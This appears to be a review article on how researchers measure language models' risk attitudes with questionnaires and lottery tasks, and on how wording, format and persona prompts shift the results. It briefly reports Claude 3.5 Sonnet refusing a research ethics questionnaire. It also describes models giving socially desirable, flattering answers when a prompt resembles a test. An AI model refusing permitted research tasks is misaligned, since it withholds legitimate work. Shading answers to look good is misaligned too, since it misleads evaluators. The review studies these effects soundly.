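|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 0.72 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 1.35 |
| moonshot-v1 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.8 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 0.36 |
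| Llama 3.2-3b | 58.0 | 61.2 | 64.0 | 2.23 |

The paper reports a mean score of 70.19 for Claude, which is impossible because none of Claude's runs scored above 40. Raw totals are whole numbers out of 250, and only one set of five totals fits the other statistics reported for Claude. As percentages, those totals are 38.0, 38.4, 38.4, 39.2 and 40.0, with a mean of 38.8.

Only ERNIE and moonshot have overlapping ranges, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the other differences between models, at least under this prompt. Individual answers may still have varied a good deal. For Llama, independent variation of about 0.8 points per answer would produce the standard deviation in the table.

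Zeng and colleagues also conclude that the models "do not become more cautious or adventurous over time". Five runs can't show this, because the model itself normally doesn't change between runs.

### A longer ethics questionnaire

Zeng and colleagues considered DOSPERT's ten ethical items too few for a detailed assessment. With help from language models, they wrote the Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS). Its 106 statements cover dishonesty for personal gain (41 statements), breaking traffic, school or work rules (30), offending others (21), bad behaviour in public places (9) and infidelity (5). Some describe petty offences, such as stepping on seats on public transport.

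Answers run from 1 to 7. The lowest possible score is therefore 106 out of 742, or 14.29%, and the midpoint is 57.14%.

| Model | DOSPERT ethical score (floor 20) | EDRAS score (floor 14.29) | Average EDRAS answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | refused | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 16.17 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 20.08 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 22.24 | 1.6 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 20 | 31.81 | 2.2 |
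| Llama 3.2-3b | 26 | 36.25 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 26 | 37.06 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9b | 22 | 39.08 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 28 | 43.13 | 3.0 |

EDRAS distinguishes some models that score the same on DOSPERT. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4-9b had the same ethical score on DOSPERT, but GLM-4-9b scored almost twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on EDRAS. ERNIE 3.5 had the lowest possible score on DOSPERT but scored well above the minimum on EDRAS. Apparently, a model's answers can rule out shoplifting and tax fraud but not minor misbehaviour.

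Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer EDRAS, although it had answered DOSPERT's ethical items. Zeng and colleagues think its safety mechanisms may be the reason. Because a refusal has no score, the ranking omits what may be the most cautious model.

The four highest scorers are small open models, and Zeng and colleagues suggest a possible link between size and ethical safeguards. However, the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The smallest of the four, Llama 3.2-3b, scored lowest among them.

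Zeng and colleagues suggest that models with high EDRAS scores may be more prone to produce unethical content, but they did not test this. They included pairs of similar statements as a consistency check, such as "taking home" and "stealing" office supplies for personal use, but they do not report how consistent the answers were. They also report no human scores, so a score of 43 is high only by comparison with the other models.

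### Financial risk tolerance

In September 2025, Wang, Li and Chen reported scores on the Grable and Lytton scale for six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each answer is worth between 1 and 4 points. A total of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 19–22 as below average, 23–28 as average, 29–32 as above average, and 33 or more as high.

The prompts were neutral, cautious or aggressive. One cautious prompt told the model to play a retiree who could not afford any losses, and one aggressive prompt told it to play a trader "completely unfazed by volatility or total loss". The last two columns of the table come from a separate test in which the same models chose between lotteries.

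| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Aggressive | Best-fitting utility function | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 | Epstein–Zin | 69.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 | CRRA | 74.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 | Epstein–Zin | 93.88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 | CRRA | 82.72% |
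| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 24.96 | 33.32 | Epstein–Zin | 73.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 21.48 | 31.40 | Saha | 60.12% |

Under neutral prompts, the scores ranged from 22.72 to 27.84, and Wang, Li and Chen class all six as average. The cautious and aggressive prompts produced scores from 14.69 to 44.60. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cautious and aggressive scores differed by 28.68 points, more than five times the largest difference between models under neutral prompts. The two instruction-tuned models' scores changed more than those of their base versions, probably because their training made them better at following instructions.

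Wang, Li and Chen describe the neutral scores as showing risk neutrality, but the scale's "average" category refers to average risk tolerance, which is different. A risk-neutral person values a gamble at exactly its average payoff, whereas a client with average risk tolerance may value it at much less. A middling total can also come from a mixture of bold and cautious answers, or from options chosen roughly at random.

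### The same models' lottery choices

The lottery test gives more detail about the six models. A typical question offered a choice between a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $200, and one with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. Wang, Li and Chen generated 10,000 pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs and 10,000 pairs with different ones. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices.

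If U is the average of a utility function u over a lottery's payoffs, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery R over the safer lottery S is

P(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(R) − U(S))))

where a larger β means that the model chooses the option with the higher U more consistently. One candidate for u is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

A γ of zero means risk neutrality, and a larger γ means more risk aversion. When γ is 1, u(x) is the logarithm of x. For each candidate function, Wang, Li and Chen estimated the parameters from one set of choices, then checked how many of the model's other choices the function predicted.

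Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was considerably more risk-averse in its choices than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though the two instruction-tuned models fall into the same category on the questionnaire and Llama had the slightly higher risk tolerance there. For Qwen, the estimated γ was 0.56, which makes an even chance of $100 or $200 worth about as much as a certain $145. Llama's best fit was the Epstein–Zin function, which economists designed for choices over time. Its risk-aversion parameter was 3.53, which makes the same gamble worth about $123.

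These estimates matter only if the function describes the choices well, as Wang, Li and Chen stress. Guessing would predict about 50% of the choices. The best functions predicted between 60% and 94% on the pairs with different average payoffs, which the table uses, and between 56% and 83% on the pairs with equal average payoffs. Wang, Li and Chen suggest that the poorly fitted models decide in a more complicated way. Partly random choices would also produce a poor fit.

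Language models whose choices are best fitted by different functions don't necessarily decide differently. Apart from a small constant added for numerical stability, the Epstein–Zin function ranks single lotteries in the same order as CRRA with the same risk aversion. CRRA with a γ of 3.53 should therefore have predicted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices about as well as Epstein–Zin did, but CRRA's reported accuracy is only 55.76%. The fitting procedure probably caused this. At that γ, CRRA utilities for payoffs of hundreds of dollars differ only by millionths, so β would have to be enormous, but the procedure started by assuming that β was small. It also assumed that γ was positive, so the CRRA fits could not have been risk-seeking.

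Some of the Qwen results are also doubtful. On the pairs with different average payoffs, the base and instruction-tuned models have identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for six of the seven functions in the results table. Two different models are very unlikely to match like this by chance, so a copying error seems probable. This makes the contrast between Llama and Qwen less certain. The evidence is cleaner for the two Llama models, which scored within about two points of each other on the questionnaire, although the best function predicted 94% of one model's choices and 70% of the other's.

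### Investor profiles

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, March 2026) reported results from a questionnaire that the brokerage Charles Schwab publishes for investors. It has two questions about how long the person will invest and five that count towards risk tolerance. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-70b, each completed it 100 times per prompt.

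The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", so even the baseline gave the model a role. Cho and colleagues then changed the role. The table gives the average risk-tolerance scores.

| Role | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
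| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Professional investing experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

By default, GPT-4o scored as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two models as moderate ones. Cho and colleagues found these differences statistically significant. However, Gemini gave almost the same answers in all 100 runs, and with so little variation even a small difference between models will be significant. The tests show that the models answered this prompt differently, but they don't establish that the models have different attitudes to risk.

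Two of the five risk-tolerance questions ask what the investor knows about investing and which investments they have owned. A language model has never owned any, so it has to invent a history. These questions also build part of the experience effect into the score, since someone with no investing experience can't plausibly claim extensive knowledge or a varied portfolio.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) used a simpler design but also assigned the models a role. It asked 30 models to answer "as an investor, not a language model assistant" whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. Each model got the question 180 times with the options in random order, and the study counted refusals separately.

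### What persona scores measure

Zeng and colleagues used persona scores to look for stereotypes, since these scores measure how the model portrays a kind of person. On DOSPERT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.8 when playing a man and 41.2 when playing a woman. As a farmer, it scored as more conservative than its baseline on social, recreational and financial risks but less concerned about health. As a freelance artist, it scored as very open to social and recreational risks.

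Four models answered EDRAS in various roles. All four scored higher, meaning a greater willingness to behave unethically, when playing people with less education. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 45.69 as someone with a technical secondary education, 41.51 as someone with a bachelor's degree and 19.14 as someone with a doctorate. The models showed a similar pattern for university prestige.

Zeng and colleagues report that, among the occupations, models scored highest as politicians and second highest as artists. This is true of three of the models, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher as an artist (43.53) than as a politician (35.71).

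The three GPT models scored higher with a persona than without one in 26 of 30 comparisons. Their default answers therefore describe someone more scrupulous than most of the people they portray. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 49.32 as a politician is poor evidence about the model's own behaviour or about politicians. To call the score a false stereotype, Zeng and colleagues would have needed answers from real politicians, which they did not have.

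### Simulated and real people

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (June 2025), Song, Liu and colleagues compared models' lottery choices with those of real people. Earlier surveys had collected the human choices from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. The researchers told GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person would. Each model made every choice three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

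Song and colleagues then estimated the risk aversion of the real and simulated respondents, using the same kind of utility function as CRRA above. Higher numbers mean more risk aversion.

| City and prompt language | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, English | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong, English | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Hong Kong, Chinese | 0.765 | 1.654 | 0.390 |
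| Dhaka, English | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing, English | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |
| Nanjing, Chinese | 0.130 | 0.951 | 0.250 |

One Sydney question offered a choice between a sure 8 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 or 0.50, which pays 10.25 on average. For someone with the real respondents' average risk aversion, the gamble is worth as much as a sure 7.3 or so, slightly less than the 8 on offer. It is worth about 5.6 with o1-mini's risk-aversion figure and about 1.7 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o portrayed people in Sydney as far more risk-averse than they were.

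GPT-4o overestimated risk aversion in all four cities. So did o1-mini, except in Hong Kong, where its simulated people were less risk-averse than the real ones. The paper's abstract omits this exception and describes both models as more risk-averse than people. With English prompts, o1-mini came closer than GPT-4o to the real averages in every city, though the difference was not statistically significant in Dhaka.

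GPT-4o nevertheless ranked the four cities correctly, from Hong Kong as the most risk-averse to Nanjing as the least, while o1-mini did not. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o had picked up real differences between the populations, because the surveys used different lotteries, which may have produced the ranking.

Prompts in Chinese made all four estimates less accurate, even though most of the original data from Hong Kong and Nanjing was collected in Chinese. The largest change was for GPT-4o in Nanjing, from 0.357 to 0.951. Song and colleagues suggest the models' mostly English training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

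The comparison concerns groups more than individuals, because Song and colleagues calculated each respondent's risk aversion from age, gender, education and income. Two people who matched on all four got the same estimate even if they had made different choices. An accurate average would not show that a model could predict a particular person's choices.

### Newer models

Researchers still give DOSPERT to older models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in written scenarios for models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

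*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) covers much newer models, but it measures their choices between bets. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were close to risk-neutral and consistently chose the bet with the highest average payoff. They did not account for how extra units of a good may be worth less to someone who already has plenty. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on the domain.

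Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most cautious of the 12 models tested with DOSPERT in 2024. Anthropic's training may make its models cautious, but two models tested with different methods are too few to establish that.

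## How much do the answers change with wording, order and answer format?

Changing only how questions are asked can move some models' average answers by more than a point on a five-point scale. Some newer models are steadier, but their answers still vary with language and presentation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from personality and opinion questionnaires, so applying it to DOSPERT requires some extrapolation. The most detailed evidence about risk comes from choices between a safer and a riskier option, not from a questionnaire.

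### Wording and negation

Early tests showed that small changes to a prompt could change a model's answers even when the meaning stayed the same. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned 39 questionnaires on personality, beliefs and values into 693 statements and asked 17 models whether they agreed with each. They then varied the punctuation, the spacing and the word before the answer. GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% of its answers, depending on the change, and the smallest Llama 2 model kept between 0% and 89%. Some of the losses were failures to answer. For example, adding a space after the final colon stopped Falcon-7B from giving any valid answers.

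Rewording the questions is a harder test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Coda-Forno and colleagues gave 12 models alternate forms of an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled the answer options. They judged the reliability acceptable for six of the 12.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, repeated this kind of check on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used seven questionnaires, none about risk, and two differently worded versions of the instructions with the same meaning. GPT-5.4's scores changed little, while some other models' scores changed more, especially on a questionnaire about moral values. They ran one version in April and the other in June, so updates to the models may account for part of the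 difference.

Shu and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each statement, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it without one. A model that agrees with the original should disagree with the reversed statement, but most of the models often did not. Difficulty with the word "not" explains only part of this, because Meyer and colleagues found that models answered oppositely worded personality items inconsistently even when none of the reversed items contained a negation. The models in that study were also inconsistent on an impulsivity scale from its risk battery, although only one of the scale's 30 items contains a negation.

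### Order, labels and number of options

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 personality items with each of three prompts from earlier studies. One prompt offered options labelled A to E, another offered options numbered 1 to 5, and the third asked for a rating from 1 to 5 without listing options. They also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the rating scale. The table shows ChatGPT's average scores, with the original order before the slash and the reversed order after it.

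| Format | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4.48 / 4.03 | 4.35 / 4.05 | 4.57 / 4.02 | 3.72 / 3.93 | 4.27 / 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 / 3.68 | 3.30 / 3.62 | 3.22 / 3.72 | 3.08 / 3.35 | 3.20 / 3.75 |
| Plain rating | 2.57 / 3.60 | 2.53 / 3.53 | 2.47 / 3.60 | 2.68 / 3.22 | 2.52 / 3.55 |

ChatGPT's openness score ranged from 2.57 to 4.48 depending on the format. The largest change from reversing the answer options was in the smallest Llama 2 model, whose extraversion score rose from 2.37 to 4.70 on the plain rating. Human studies cited by Gupta and colleagues found that reversing the options does not change people's results.

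The letter and number prompts also differ in the wording of the options and in whether the statement comes before or after them, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

The scores may not measure personality either. With the lettered options reversed, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. Meyer and colleagues count 27 of those items as reverse-keyed. Either the model gave perfectly opposite answers to the two kinds of item, or Gupta and colleagues averaged the answers without reversing any. The second is much more likely, and it would mean these scores measure how readily a model agrees with statements in general. It would also explain why ChatGPT's five scores tend to rise and fall together when the format changes.

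The order of the options still affected models released later. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the four options of a depression questionnaire, numbered 0 to 3, so that higher numbers meant less depression. After the scores were converted back, those of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model were significantly lower than with the original order, while those of a Qwen model were slightly higher, so no single correction would suit every model.

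The number of points on the scale seems to matter less, provided there are at least four. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared rating scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on opinion questions. The models' answers fitted survey data about equally well with four or more points, but much worse with two. Reversing the direction of a rating scale usually made no significant difference, although reversing multiple-choice options did. The similar fit with four or more points is mildly reassuring for comparisons between the five-point and seven-point forms of DOSPERT, but overall fit can stay the same while answers to individual questions change.

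Relationships between scores can stay the same when the answer format changes. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways of handling emotions. More conscientious characters were less likely to show their real feelings. The same pattern appeared, with a correlation of −0.52, when the model instead rated its likelihood of using each strategy from 1 to 5.

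### Earlier questions and language

A questionnaire can influence what a model does later in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them a related task. When the questionnaire described a particular strategy, such as turning over cards cautiously, the models tended to adopt it in the same conversation without being told to. Moving the task to a separate conversation barely changed the models' behavior on a test of implicit bias, but it did change their behavior on a test of whether they gave in to other people's opinions. The study didn't measure how one DOSPERT item influences the next, but its results are a good reason to run the items separately as well as in sequence.

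Scores also vary with the language of the questionnaire. For *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) translated 21 questionnaires from English into seven other languages and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 43 of the questionnaires' 112 subscales, the average score in at least one language differed from the English score by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum, or between a quarter of a point and about one point on a five-point scale. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Xie and colleagues used machine translation and checked only a sample by hand, so the translations may account for some of the differences.

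In Shao and colleagues' tests, switching between Chinese and English raised some scores and lowered others. After up to five attempts per item, the models had given no valid answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. A classifier trained on the models' English answers and refusals could still identify which of the nine models had produced a set of Chinese responses up to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

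The closest evidence on risk comes from Song and colleagues' lottery study, where GPT-4o simulated people in Nanjing as much more risk-averse when the prompt was in Chinese. The study tested how the model simulates other people, so the result may not apply to a questionnaire about the model itself.

### Framing and the switching point

The best-known framing effect concerns gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, November 2026) tested a different framing. Its prompts always counted lives saved, but some stated the expected number and others left the model to work it out. The study measured choices rather than self-reports.

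The model plays an incident commander after an earthquake, wildfire or chemical spill. The safer option has a 60% chance of saving 40 people, so it saves 24 on average. The riskier option has a 40% chance of saving N people, so it saves 0.4N on average. These averages are equal when N is 60. A risk-neutral model should switch to the riskier option at about that point, while a risk-averse one should need a larger N.

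A fixed choice list includes only preset values of N, such as 60, 90 and 120. A model that switches at 65 gives the same answers as one that switches at 85, because both choose the safer option at 60 and the riskier one at 90. Closer spacing would separate them, but most of the extra questions would be far from the switching point and reveal little.

Cohen and colleagues instead chose each value of N based on the previous answers. At each step they asked the question 50 times, in separate conversations at temperature 1. The model divided seven priority points between the options, a format meant to reduce refusals, and they counted an average above 3.5 for the riskier option as a preference for it. The search started at N = 60. It doubled N while the model preferred the safer option, or halved it while the model preferred the riskier one, until it had a value on each side of the switching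 point. It then repeatedly tested the midpoint and stopped when the two bounds were at most five people apart.

Here is a search with invented averages:

| Step | N | Average points for the riskier option | Preferred option | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2.9 | safer | above 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 4.6 | riskier | 60 to 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 3.9 | riskier | 60 to 90 |
| 4 | 75 | 3.3 | safer | 75 to 90 |
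| 5 | 82 | 3.6 | riskier | 75 to 82 |
| 6 | 78 | 3.4 | safer | 78 to 82 |

The search stops after 300 queries and returns the midpoint, 80. At that value the riskier option saves 32 people on average, so this model chooses the riskier option only when it would save about eight more people on average than the safer one.

In the real study, 46 of the 48 searches took between five and eight steps, or 250 to 400 queries. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a list with values five people apart would have needed about 750 queries, even if it covered only the range where the switching points fell, but they did not run one. The method assumes that a model which prefers the riskier option at one value of N will prefer it at every higher value, and none of the 48 searches contradicted this.

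All the models except the two from Anthropic, six of the eight, had median switching points between 58 and 62, whether or not the prompt stated the expected value. A model that always chose the option with the higher expected value would also switch at 58, 60 or 62, so the method cannot detect such small departures from risk neutrality. Besides the Anthropic models, the table includes the two Google models, which sometimes chose the option that would save fewer people on average. The last two columns compare how often this happened at the values of N that Cohen and colleagues used with both kinds of prompt.

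| Model | Switching point, expected value unstated | Switching point, stated | Lower-value choices, unstated | Lower-value choices, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 58 | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 58 | 27.7% | 3.2% |

Stating the expected value made all four models follow it more closely. Without it, the Anthropic models erred only towards the safer option, and the Google models almost only towards the riskier one. The shift in Sonnet's switching point is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 8 people. Haiku's shift is larger but less certain, with an interval of 0 to 18.

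The models may not have calculated the expected value until they saw it in the prompt, or they may have given the printed number extra weight. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one pair of probabilities, so the switching points might differ for a 5% chance of saving many more people. Most preferences were weak, with the model splitting the points four to three, the narrowest margin possible, in 59% of the answers.

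### Social desirability and familiar questions

Social desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show this bias on personality questionnaires. When a prompt included more of the questions, making it easier to recognise as a personality test, the models' answers moved towards the more desirable end of each trait.

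The newer models tested by Shao and colleagues also gave flattering answers, scoring high as a group on concern for others and low on dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. Training to be helpful and harmless would produce such answers even if the models never detected that they were being tested. To show that being tested changes the answers, researchers have to vary how much the prompt looks like a test, as Salecha and colleagues did.

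Xie and colleagues told models that they were taking a psychological test and asked for their authentic feelings. The share of valid answers rose from 70% to 90%, but scores changed little, rising on average by 3.3% of the maximum or falling by 2.1%. The questions probably looked like a test even without the announcement, so the small change in scores doesn't show that social desirability is weak.

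On DOSPERT, social desirability should lower the ethical and health scores most, because few people admire cheating or driving without a seat belt. There is less reason for it to lower the recreational scores. The models tested by Zeng and colleagues fit this pattern, with very low ethical scores and much higher recreational ones, but safety training could also have produced it. Reverse-keyed items would not show which explanation is right, because a model that answers to look careful would rate itself unlikely to drive without a seat belt and likely to wear one, just as a genuinely careful respondent would.

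A model's training text could also easily include DOSPERT itself, because researchers have published all 30 items, the scoring rules and typical human results. The model might then reproduce the answers that usually accompany the items.

Models' answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items disagreed more on risk measures than on personality tests. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because models are more familiar with personality tests, which probably appear far more often in training text. They did not test this explanation, and the risk battery differs in other ways, such as including behavioural tasks. If they are right, studies of personality questionnaires may underestimate how much models' answers to risk questionnaires change with the format.

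A direct test would compare DOSPERT's items with new ones describing equally risky activities. Zeng and colleagues' ethics questionnaire does not provide this comparison, because many of its statements describe much milder misconduct. Cohen and colleagues invented the places, dates and details of the disasters in their choice tasks, which was a sensible precaution.

### Random variation and systematic shifts

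Repeating a questionnaire reduces random variation between runs but does nothing about a shift caused by the format. We can write a single answer as

answer = a + d + e

where a is the model's average across all reasonable formats, d is the shift caused by the chosen format, and e is the random variation in that run. Across many runs, e averages out to zero, but d is the same every time.

Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation of 1 point and the shifts between formats have a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error in estimating a from F formats with R runs each is

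√(0.5² / F + 1² / (F × R))

With one format and ten runs, this is 0.59 points. Using 100 runs of the same format would reduce it only to 0.51, but spreading the 100 runs over ten formats would reduce it to 0.19.

Zeng and colleagues found little variation between five runs of DOSPERT, but this shows only that random variation was small in the format they chose. Kocielnik and colleagues read the answer probabilities for DOSPERT directly, which removes random variation but not the effects of wording, order and answer format.

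The disaster study contains examples of both random and systematic variation. When the expected value wasn't stated, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 50 answers to the same question often split both ways, so its choices of the lower-value option were largely random. Sonnet's were systematic, with at least 40 of its 50 answers favouring the safer option at five of the six values of N between 60 and its switching point. More repetitions would only have confirmed this pattern.

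*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two answers. This cancels a preference for a position or a number, but it can also hide that preference. A model that picks 2 on a seven-point scale whichever way the scale runs would average 4 after reverse-scoring, the same as a model that answers "not sure" both times. Researchers should therefore also report the two answers separately. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every format equally, as social desirability may.

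## Do consistent answers show a risk attitude or a response bias?

Researchers usually start by checking for consistency when they want to show that a questionnaire works on language models. If models that give high ratings for their likelihood of gambling also give high ratings for buying speculative shares, the cause could be a single attitude to risk, or it could be that some models tend to answer higher than others whatever the question. Reverse-keyed items can separate the two explanations, because a risk-seeking respondent should give low answers to them, while a respondent that habitually answers high should not.

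When Meyer and colleagues used questionnaire items to compare 56 models, response bias explained most of the differences between the models. Some studies of how one model's answers change from prompt to prompt have produced results more favorable to the questionnaires.

### Evidence in favour of the scores

The best case for questionnaire scores comes from personality research. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related characteristics such as mood, aggression and creativity.

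To get enough variation to analyse, the researchers put a short self-description before each item, for example "I like to remodel homes". Fifty descriptions, five introductory phrases and five ways of presenting the answer options made 1,250 combinations. The researchers treated each combination as a simulated respondent and gave it every questionnaire, so they could correlate scores across questionnaires.

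Models trained to follow instructions scored well on reliability, especially the large ones. Reliability figures for Google's Flan-PaLM 62B averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while Cronbach's alpha for the base model of the same size ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The table shows how well the two personality questionnaires agreed for some of the models.

| Model | Average correlation between the two questionnaires, same trait | Average lead over correlations with other traits |
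|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.40 before accepting that a model's scores distinguished the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell short despite its high first figure. Many of the scores also related to other measures as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for instance, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. Their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), claims reliable and valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

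A response bias cannot explain the highest of these reliabilities. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 items per trait, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. If the simulated respondents differed only in how high they tended to answer, alpha could not exceed about 0.59 with 40% of the items reversed, even if the answers contained no noise. Values in the 0.90s mean that respondents who agreed with "extraverted" items also tended to disagree with "introverted" ones.

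However, as with other persona prompts, the high alpha measures how coherently a model portrays different people, and it provides little evidence of how the model answers without a persona description.

Even a model's ability to portray people consistently may depend on the prompts. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) also gave models persona descriptions and had them answer a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4's answers only partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not separate them at all. No model reproduced the five-factor structure of human answers. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, had rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's reliability as excellent. The two studies used different questionnaires and prompts, and nobody has established which difference matters.

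### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale and θ is the respondent's trait, in the same units. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b shifts every answer up or down by the same amount, and ε is the remainder for each item.

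Averaging over many items removes most of ε. The average answer to the forward-keyed items is then

F = θ + b

and the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items is

R = 2m − θ + b

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, whereas a stronger bias raises both. Half the difference between the two averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

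A hypothetical model answers a risk questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, with midpoint m = 3. It averages 4.2 on items such as "I enjoy taking chances with money" and 3.8 on items such as "I stay away from risky bets". Half the difference between these averages is 0.2, so the estimated trait is θ = 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale. The mean of the two averages is 4.0, so the estimated bias is b = 4.0 − 3 = 1.0, which means the model answers one point too high on both kinds of item.

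The usual scoring gives very different results for this model depending on the items:

| Items used | Score |
|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 4.2 |
| A quarter reverse-keyed | 3.7 |
| Half reverse-keyed | 3.2 |
| Reverse-keyed only, recoded as 6 − 3.8 | 2.2 |

A researcher could make the same model appear risk-seeking or cautious by changing the share of items that are reverse-keyed. If that share is p, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the model's risk attitude and b is its response bias. The bias enters in full when p is 0 and cancels when p is 0.5. Meyer and colleagues call the degree to which an instrument balances its items this way its response orthogonality, which is highest when half the items are reversed.

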